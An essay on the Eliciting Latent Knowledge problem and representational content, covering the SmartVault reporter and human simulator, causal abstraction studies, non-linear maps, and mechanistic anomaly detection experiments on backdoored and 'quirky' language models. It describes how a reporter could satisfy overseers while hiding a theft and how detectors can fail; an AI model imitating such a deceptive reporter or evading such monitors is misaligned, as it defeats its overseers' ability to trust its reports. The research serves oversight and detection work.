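A question can seem clear when it isn't. Before 1863, nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose that in 1763 a plan somehow changes a man's piece of jadeite into nephrite, and he then asks whether his jade is still in the vault. By his own standard, the answer is yes. If it later turns out that he had good reason to care about the difference, the reporter met his requirement and still failed to warn him. The reporter could add that its answer leaves out a distinction he doesn't know about, but a powerful predictor may make so many such distinctions that nearly every answer would include this warning.

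The word "relevant" causes a similar problem in broader versions of the requirement. Chalmers wants a system to log "all of the relevant propositional attitudes" of an AI. Both what the AI believes and which of its beliefs are relevant depend on someone's purposes. ARC's reporter has an easier task because the owner's question determines what is relevant, but it helps only an owner who asks the right question.

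### A convenient dictionary

Choosing purposes last is dangerous, and we can see this by describing the reporter as a dictionary that matches the owner's sentences with states of the predictor. Logicians would call a sentence true under such an interpretation if the matching state obtains. We can often make a sentence true in this sense just by changing the dictionary.

For example, suppose the vault also has a vibration sensor whose readings depend slightly on whether the diamond is on its pedestal. People can't interpret the readings, but the predictor has to forecast them, so it tracks the diamond even when a screen blocks the camera. One of its states, g, is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. Another, s, is 1 if there is a screen in front of the camera. The table compares two dictionary entries for "the diamond is in the vault".

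| Case | g | s | Viewer's answer | Entry: "g is 1" | Entry: "g is 1 or s is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in plain view | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Screen up, diamond in place | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screen up, diamond taken | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |

A reporter that uses the second entry reads the predictor's real states and translates them faithfully according to its dictionary, yet it gives exactly the same answers as the human simulator. So a single undetected theft among the training labels would favour the second entry, just as it favours the simulator.

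The four cases have four different combinations of g and s, and a dictionary can assign yes or no to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible entries, one for every pattern of answers. Even a reporter that always says yes is telling the truth under the entry "g is 1 or g is 0". A dictionary can make any reporter's answers true unless the reporter answers the same question differently when the predictor is in exactly the same state, which will seldom happen in a large network.

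Egan's restrictions on content would rule out most of these entries, but they would allow "g is 1 or s is 1" if we are explaining why people like the SmartVault's plans, because viewers are satisfied exactly when the diamond is there or a screen hides its absence. A builder who could choose the explanatory purpose last would choose this one and declare that the human simulator reports what the predictor knows.

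The owner can prevent this by insisting that "diamond" means what he meant by it when he asked. Christiano and colleagues picture the direct translator similarly. They admit that they can't say precisely what its dictionary should do, or even why the right dictionary should exist. Their rough idea is that it maps the predictor's states to the parts of reality they correspond to, and then maps those parts to the person's concepts. In the table, g corresponds to the diamond and "g is 1 or s is 1" doesn't. We know this only because we wrote the example, and in a real network we would have to find out what corresponds to the diamond.

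Passing many tests isn't enough to show that a dictionary is right. Suppose a reporter's answers pass 20 consistency tests that we would expect true answers to pass, such as never placing the diamond in two rooms at once. If an arbitrary dictionary had an even chance of passing each test independently, it would pass all 20 about once in a million times, so a pass would be strong evidence. But if the reporter searches for a dictionary that passes, the one it finds will pass whether or not it's right, so passing is almost no evidence that it's right. Christiano and colleagues hoped to tell reporters apart by their reasons for being consistent. They also warn that when human concepts are very complicated functions of a model's internal states, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that its evaluators are looking for.

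### Asking about reasons instead of knowledge

The owner could also stop asking what the predictor knows and rely on mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks only whether an output arises for the usual reasons. The Alignment Research Center says in its description of the method that it ultimately doesn't care about the semantics, only about realistic situations in which people appear to be safe.

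A sceptic might object that the method succeeds only by definition. A counterexample would be a case in which the predictor knows the diamond is gone but the usual explanation of its forecast still applies. If knowing that the diamond is gone automatically counts as a departure from the usual explanation, no such case is possible.

One good response is to look for a case in which nearly everyone would say that the model knew, although no explanation separates it from the ordinary cases. A better one is to leave knowledge out and look for a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the sensors without the test detecting it, because that would be a failure whatever "knows" means.

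Smaller experiments can also be described without referring to knowledge. The Alignment Research Center suggests that an attacker train a network to do an ordinary task on clean inputs but to give very large outputs on certain others, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. The defender gets a set of clean inputs and has to recognise when a new output is large because of the backdoor. The attacker knows the right answer in every case, so nobody has to interpret the network to mark the test. The task becomes harder if the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor, which is the order the worst-case requirement needs.

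Another suggested test uses a Game of Life grid of 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training case where the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same 200-step delay. The method should distinguish this case from the training cases, and we can check whether it did by looking at the grid.

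However, dropping the word "knows" doesn't remove our purposes. They still affect four choices:

- The regularity to explain. If the owner chooses "the picture stays the same from one moment to the next", an empty pedestal fits the pattern as well as a diamond does, since undisturbed objects stay where they are in both cases. He would need "a diamond stays in the picture".
- The cases to trust. Suppose a thief swapped the diamond for a fake before the trusted footage begins. The usual reason for the picture is then that the *fake* stays put, and if someone secretly returned the real diamond, the test would raise an alarm.
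- The value of ε, which partly determines whether rare but honest defences also cause alarms.
- The division into smaller reasons. The Alignment Research Center wants this to resemble choosing terms from a sum. If we could instead train a classifier to sort individual cases into good and bad as it liked, it could always find an excuse to reject the case in front of it.

These choices are easier to write down than a person's explanatory purposes, and once we have made them, the test can cover every predictor and every input, which is an improvement over using "knows". But the method no longer gives the owner what he originally asked for, because an alarm shows only that something unusual is behind the forecast, not whether the cause is a thief or a clever new defence.

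We may also need words like "know" to describe the reasons for a model's output. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, a language model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. One possible reason is that the model doesn't know the answer, and another is that it thinks the character doesn't. A detector only has to distinguish the two mechanisms, but someone who wants to find out which one produced the answer still has to interpret them.

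### Which kind of knowledge the owner needs

An owner who wants answers as well as alarms could choose whichever notion of knowledge would reduce his risk. Some notions clearly wouldn't. If knowing is just forecasting observations well, the predictor knows a great deal about footage, but the owner learns nothing from this about the room. If something counts as knowledge only when human science would eventually agree on it, a predictor could exploit a fact about transistors that people would never discover, and the reporter could withhold it without violating the requirement. The requirement would be easier to meet because it excluded an attack it was meant to cover.

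A more useful notion measures knowledge by what it lets someone do. Alice knows something about cars if she can drive to the shop, and more if she can get there in a car that has broken down. We could ask how much better the owner would protect his diamond if he could use the information inside the predictor. This measure explicitly depends on goals. We could use the owner's goal alone, or include other goals so that the predictor could also count as knowing things that don't matter to him. But to measure how much the information helped him, we would first need a way to get it to him, which was the original problem.

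The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that someone knows a proposition if it is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Her belief *tracks* the truth if it meets the last two conditions. We could apply these conditions to the reporter's answers and ignore the predictor's beliefs. The owner would then want the reporter to say "the diamond is there" when it is there and not otherwise.

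The word "would" in Nozick's test can be read in two ways. Suppose a predictor sees whether someone pushes the first domino in a row and forecasts whether the last one will fall. In 100 of 1,000 runs, nobody pushes the first domino, and in one other run somebody pushes it after gluing down the last. The last domino therefore stays up in 101 runs, and the predictor is right about 100 of them. On the first reading, we count how often the predictor is right when the last domino stays up, which is about 99% of the time. On the second, we consider what it would forecast if we reached in and held up the last domino. It would still forecast a fall, so it fails the test on this reading, even though it seems to know how falling dominoes work.

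The frequency reading seems better for ordinary use, but it depends on how often exceptions like glued-down dominoes occur, and the SmartVault's search could change that. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 makes the footage look good and gets a false "yes" from the reporter. A search through a million plans will find about 100 of them. If deceiving the reporter is easier than stopping a real thief, the search may well choose one of these plans. So the owner needs the reporter to be reliable on the plans that a powerful search would find, which brings back something close to the worst-case requirement.

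Demanding that the reporter always give the true answer is too much, though, because the predictor itself may not know about some thefts. One proposal defines the right answer by a complete record of the predictor's computation. The reporter should give the probability that the diamond is there, as judged by an ideally careful person who has studied the whole record. This doesn't require us to identify any state as a belief. If that person can find no reason to think the record tracks the diamond, it is at least doubtful that the predictor knew where the diamond was.

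This version handles the scratch case well. A careful person who knew about thieves and scratches would notice the relevant state and become suspicious, whatever we chose to say the state was about. However, nobody has a method for training such a reporter, and the standard relies heavily on human reasoning. The standard may also demand too much, because a brilliant reader could infer things from the record that the predictor never worked out. A grandmaster reading a list of a chess player's calculations might see a winning move that the player missed, but we wouldn't say the player had known it.

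### Beliefs that nothing stores

The chess player's case points to a difficulty for any requirement about what a predictor believes, because a predictor may store some facts fairly directly and leave others implicit. Suppose the predictor has one state for a thief standing outside the vault at 9:00 and another for the same thief beside the pedestal at 9:01, but none for his coming through the door. A good reporter should still say that he came in.

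But a bad reporter also fills gaps. A student who has read half of a novel can write a plausible account of the rest by relying on what usually happens in novels. Similarly, a reporter might detect the thief beside the pedestal and infer that the diamond is gone because thieves usually take diamonds. It might be right nearly every time in training without using the states that correspond to the diamond.

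The predictor's behavior distinguishes some of these cases. If it forecasts a draught from the open door and footsteps inside the vault, its forecasts already depend on the thief having come in. If its forecasts would be the same whether or not he took the diamond, the reporter's claim that he took it comes from the reporter's own general knowledge. The owner might find that claim useful as a guess, but he shouldn't mistake it for something the predictor inferred.

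A predictor can also store a fact that isn't one of its beliefs. To forecast what a thief will do, it may need to represent what the thief and the guard each think is in the vault. If the guard is always right in training, a reporter could learn to read out the guard's beliefs instead of the predictor's own, and its answers would be wrong once somebody fooled the guard. The remedy is again to look at how the predictor uses its states. It uses its representation of the guard's beliefs to forecast where the guard will walk, and if it also tracks the diamond, it uses other states to forecast how the pedestal will vibrate.

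Looking at how the predictor uses its stored information is less help in deciding which consequences of that information the reporter should include. It would be absurd to let the reporter omit that the thief came in, or to require every theorem that follows from the positions of the atoms. We have to draw the line between these extremes according to what we want from the report. For example, the owner could decide in advance that the reporter must include whatever a competent guard would conclude within a minute from the facts the predictor relies on. Another owner might allow an hour, but either limit could apply to every predictor that training might produce.

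## Do the internals of trained networks fix a single interpretation?

Someone who can choose a dictionary freely can make almost any reporter count as honest, at least when the predictor is imaginary. Real networks might allow less freedom in that choice. Researchers can read every weight in a network, record all its activity and change any part of it, which nobody can do with a brain. They can therefore check whether a network's mechanism fits one explanation or many.

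Most of these experiments test which *algorithm* a network runs, and few test what its states are about. This matters for Egan, because she thinks the algorithm is a fact about the mechanism and only the cognitive content is a gloss. If many algorithms fit a network equally well, that is first a problem for her theory proper, and only then possible support for her view of content. Even if only one algorithm fits, its variables might still have no definite content.

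### Swapping parts of a computation

Researchers who claim that a network runs a certain algorithm usually rely on *causal abstraction*. They match each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network, then make corresponding changes to both. If the outputs always change in the same way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

One common test task presents two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results. The following small network runs it. The example is adapted from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Geiger, Harding and Icard. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and the first layer has four units:

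- max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), whose sum we can call a
- max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃), whose sum we can call b

So a is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and b does the same for the second pair. The later layers compute y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). We read y = 0 as "yes" and anything higher as "no".

If the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, then a is 0, b is 1 and y is 0.01, so the answer is no. If we then run the network on 0, 1, 1, 1 and copy the values of the first two units into the original run, a changes to 1, y falls to 0, and the answer becomes yes. The algorithm's answer also goes from no to yes if we change its first result from "match" to "no match" and leave the second alone. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed correspondence between the network and the algorithm by the share of swaps in which both give the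 same output.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and others trained one on the same task, they couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units. This can happen if, for example, the algorithm needs two results, s and t, but one unit holds s + t and another holds s − t. Neither unit holds s, but half their sum equals s. We can find s by re-describing the two units with a *linear* map, which only multiplies activities by constants and adds them up. A rotation, which is one such map, was enough to reveal the algorithm in the trained network. Using these maps raises the question of how much re-describing we should allow.

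### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual standards. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of three units each and computed XOR ("exactly one input is 1").

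They searched in two ways. First, they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still give all the right answers when everything else is removed, and interpreted each unit in them as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 each. Second, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where swaps would give the right results. They tried two of the 56 possible algorithms for XOR, found that both fitted perfectly, and counted 159 ways of placing them.

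These rivals attribute different intermediate steps to the network. For example, one algorithm for XOR checks whether either input is 1 and whether both are, while another checks for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Only the first algorithm has a variable for "both". Méloux and colleagues didn't add to the count by swapping the labels 0 and 1, so this isn't just the relabelling that caused problems for mathematical content. Some of the variety arises as it does in Shagrir's three-level device, because a unit with several levels of activity can be divided at more than one point.

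As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and under 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the effect was no longer clear beyond four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search the earlier layers, so they don't know whether any of these circuits is part of a valid circuit for the whole network.

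This is strong evidence that the standard tests are too permissive, but weaker evidence that nothing about the network favours one explanation. Suppose a firm has two accountants who each keep a complete set of books. Each would pass as a "perfect circuit" because either could do the job alone, but in fact both keep the books. Similarly, a part of a network that could produce the answers by itself needn't be the only part that produces them. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for all the units, and to show that the ones it leaves out make no difference. Méloux and colleagues recommend something like this. They doubt that a preference for simpler circuits would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it has one more unit.

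They also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different quantities but make identical predictions. Perhaps an explanation of a network likewise only has to let us predict and control it. Egan takes a similarly pragmatic view of content, but this proposal would extend the pragmatism to the algorithm, which she wants to keep independent of our purposes.

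### When any mapping will do

The definition of causal abstraction lets us bend or scramble a layer, not just rotate it, before looking for an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if these transformations are not restricted, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under fairly weak conditions. It must be possible to list the inputs, and the network must be large enough for the algorithm to fit. Different inputs must leave every layer in different states, and every output must be reachable from some state of each layer. The theorem covers interventions that replace values in the network or algorithm with the values it would have on other inputs.

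This works, roughly, because a complicated enough map can identify the input from a layer's state if no two inputs leave the layer in the same state. The map can then compute the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, it can select a state that makes the rest of the network give whatever output the algorithm requires. The map is then doing the computation that we wanted to credit to the network, much as the reporter's dictionary could.

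A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. Their first task was the one with two pairs of objects, where each object was now a list of four numbers. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones, which were small neural networks that can be run in reverse. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seems to show where in the network the computation happens. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly, which removed that information. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80%.

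A third algorithm copied the first object and did everything else in one step. Every kind of map scored only about 50% on this one, roughly chance for a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the difficulty of learning the maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but the difficulty arose only with this algorithm.

The second task used language models. Given "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", a model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other name. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size *before training*. For the largest model, which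 began to get the answers right only after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. (The theorem doesn't cover the models that failed the task, so the experiments went further than the proof.)

Nobody thinks that a model with random weights computes who gave the coin to whom. So the experiment shows that a perfect score on these swaps, from an unrestricted map, is no evidence that a network runs an algorithm. Egan's remark that mappings are easy to find was about static matches between states and numbers, and philosophers have often replied that a causal test would make them hard to find. On this evidence, a causal test does so only if we also restrict the map. However, we are confident that the random model doesn't run the algorithm, which suggests that there is a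 fact about whether a network runs one. A theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't rule out a good reason for restricting them.

Sutter and colleagues found one such reason when they tested the map on people's names that weren't used to learn it. The map now scored badly, apparently because it had learned only which states went with which names, and nothing more general about givers and receivers. They conclude that maps should have to work beyond the cases used to find them. They are also inclined to trust linear maps more, since those maps' scores followed what the model could do, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have been doing some of the task.

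### Whose limits are these?

Surprisingly, Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to conclude from the theorem that the network really does implement all those algorithms, because we can use each map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is explanatory.

They illustrate this with another device for the task with two pairs. It works out whether the first pair matches, separately works out the final answer from all four inputs at once, and copies that answer to the output. No part records whether the second pair matches, but we can always deduce this from the device's other states. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A suitable map therefore supplies the missing variable. But to set that variable to a value of our choice, we have to replace the rule by which the device computes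 its answer, because setting a single part isn't enough. Many people would deny that this device checks the second pair, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think such intuitions are about what makes a good explanation.

They would choose between maps mainly by how well each one helps us predict behaviour in new cases. If a child does the task by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also be able to do it with arrows, provided they can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. We would learn little about what the child can do from an explanation that held only for the original pictures. They cite research on language models in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find the variables in an algorithm. This helped predict whether a model would still succeed at a modified task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. A map unrelated to how a network works probably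 won't help with such predictions, because nothing in the network would make new inputs produce the states that the map requires.

These limits come partly from the network and partly from us. Whether a map that fits one set of inputs also fits another is a fact about the network, and our preferences can't make the map with the wrong names succeed. But we decide which new cases count as the same task. Someone studying how a model handles familiar names may be satisfied with a map that fails on unfamiliar ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that good explanations depend partly on the goals and background of the people who use them, and they expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks.

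The network also only partly justifies the preference for linear maps. If a linear map can recover some information, later parts of the network can probably use it easily. But researchers have trained small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that store symbols in a clearly non-linear way. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable stored like that in a pretrained large language model, but another model might contain one.

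If we judge descriptions by prediction, "something diamond-like is in view" describes state D in the vault example better than "the diamond is in the vault", because only the first gives the right forecast when the diamond is a fake. But when we use this test, we still assume that we want to explain forecasts.

Mistakes cause another problem for anyone who hopes to infer content from an algorithm. Imagine a network that judges whether two pictures match and is right about 999 pairs out of 1,000. On the last pair, which doesn't match, it enters the state it normally uses for matching pairs. We can describe it as checking whether the pictures match, in which case it made one mistake, or as checking whether they match *or are that particular pair*, in which case it made none. The second description is more accurate, so if we chose descriptions by accuracy alone, we would never count the network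 as wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation here only if we sometimes prefer the less accurate algorithm.

They suggest two grounds for preferring it. One is that it is simpler, which makes it convenient for us, but trained networks also seem to favour simple solutions. The other is that a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. The second ground would be more useful against Egan because it wouldn't depend on what any observer wanted to explain. For a prediction model, though, training would have corrected only the errors that showed up in the footage.

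### The same interpretation, whatever it is

It may be possible to tell that two networks work the same way without first describing how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares whole families of implementations, so researchers don't have to choose a single circuit from the thousands that might fit.

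To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They check whether two variants of one network resemble each other more than they resemble the other network. Resemblance here means that a linear map can turn one network's activity into the other's, and the reverse. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variants of one should resemble each other no more than they resemble the other network, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and the score is 1. If the variants of one network always resemble each other more, the score is 0.

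They first tried this on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four that sorted the list and two that relied on counting, and generated 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01.

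Sun and Toneva also compared how language models name the person who receives something. Other researchers had already found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The new method's results matched this finding, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they couldn't establish why.

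The 0.43 depends on both the network and our choices. Two networks that sort a list in different ways use the same method if we only distinguish sorting from counting, but not if we also care how they sort. Sun and Toneva's definition applies only once someone has chosen a level of detail and a class of permitted maps. Treating each network as a single box would make all networks with the same outputs equivalent, while demanding a match in every detail would make only exact copies equivalent. They argue that a definition without a chosen level would give absurd results.

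Egan could welcome most of this. Once we have chosen a level, measurement can settle whether two networks are alike, which fits her view that computation is real even though we choose how to describe it. But the method can't establish what any state represents. Visua and Twin Visua are physical duplicates, so they would count as equivalent at every level. Someone who thinks that content is real and depends on the environment would expect this result too.

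### Alice, Bob and the faulty rule

Detecting an anomaly requires less from an interpretation, since we need to know only whether the model produced an output in the usual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on models trained to answer in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

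The experiment used two models trained in this way, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors learned what was normal from a trusted set of easy Alice questions, and were then tested on distinguishing hard Alice questions from hard Bob questions, with names that weren't in the trusted set. An earlier version used only one name for each character. Adding more names generally made the task harder, which suggests that detectors had been picking up on the name itself.

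Some detectors measured how far the model's activity was from its average on trusted questions, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Others compared a case with its nearest trusted neighbours. A third type estimated how much interfering with parts of the network would change the answer, which comes closer to identifying the reason for the answer. Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen Bob question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen Alice question, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average over detectors and the best result for four subjects.

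| Subject | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | Faulty rule not learned | Faulty rule not learned |

No detector worked for both models on every subject. Among those given only trusted questions in advance, the best overall averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. One that was also given the unlabelled test questions reached 0.936 and 0.791. The best results in the table make the method look better than it is, because the owner of a vault couldn't pick the best detector for his case unless he already knew which plans were bad.

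Some of the low scores are not clear failures of detection. Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on three of the subjects, so there was no anomaly to find. For city populations, the correct answer was always "true" for the easy Alice questions and never "true" for the hard ones, so even the normal test cases looked unlike the trusted ones. Mistral's detectors worked despite this difference, but Llama's didn't. The low score on sentiment is harder to excuse, because Llama clearly learned the faulty rule and detection was still poor.

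The most encouraging result is that the best detector for Mistral scored 0.926 even on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. On these questions, the output is the same for Alice and Bob and only the route to it differs, just as footage of a real diamond can look the same as footage of a picture of one. But the detector may have responded to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than its use of the faulty rule.

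This experiment doesn't test ARC's detection rule, because the detectors mostly looked for unusual activity and not for an explanation of the trusted answers. It does show that a difference in mechanism can be real, since the experimenters put it there, and still be hard to find by examining the network's internals. It has little bearing on Egan's view of content. We know which rule is mistaken because we know what the questions mean, but the detector's success doesn't depend on which one it is, since a perfect detector would have flagged Alice if the trusted cases had come from Bob.

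### Words that a model is ready to say

More recent work does try to read contents from a network's activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each input would change each output. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures an internal activation's causal effect on a model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and uses this to identify the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

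A unit's effect on the model's output is a better basis for a label than someone's impression of which inputs activate the unit. If changing an activation makes the word "diamond" more likely, that is a causal fact about the model, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. It is less certain that the activation represents a *concept* of diamonds, because "diamond" can also mean a suit of cards or a baseball field. The label may also depend on which texts are used to measure the effect. Suppose an activation raises only the score for "diamond" in texts about jewellery, by 4, and only the score for "base" in texts about baseball, by 2. Averaged over nine jewellery texts and one baseball text, the effects are 3.6 for "diamond" and 0.2 for "base". With the proportions reversed, they are 0.4 and 1.8, so the label changes even though the network is the same.

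Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe these representations as a reportable part of the activity in a band of the model's middle layers. In the brain theory that inspired this work, a global workspace is a small set of contents available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing happens without them. The lens alone can't establish that a model has one. Researchers would have to change the contents and see whether the model's reasoning changes accordingly, as well as its choice of words. Even then, the interventions would show only that a state plays the role we would expect of a thought about diamonds. Egan could accept this as part of the theory proper and still regard "a thought about diamonds" as a gloss, whereas Shea could take the same role as part of what makes the description true.

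In the vault case, the main limitation is that how readily a state turns into a word is only evidence about what the model might output. A human simulator would also readily output "diamond" when a screen shows a picture of one. And if a model tracks the theft in processing that is never close to producing a word, a word-based lens could miss it.
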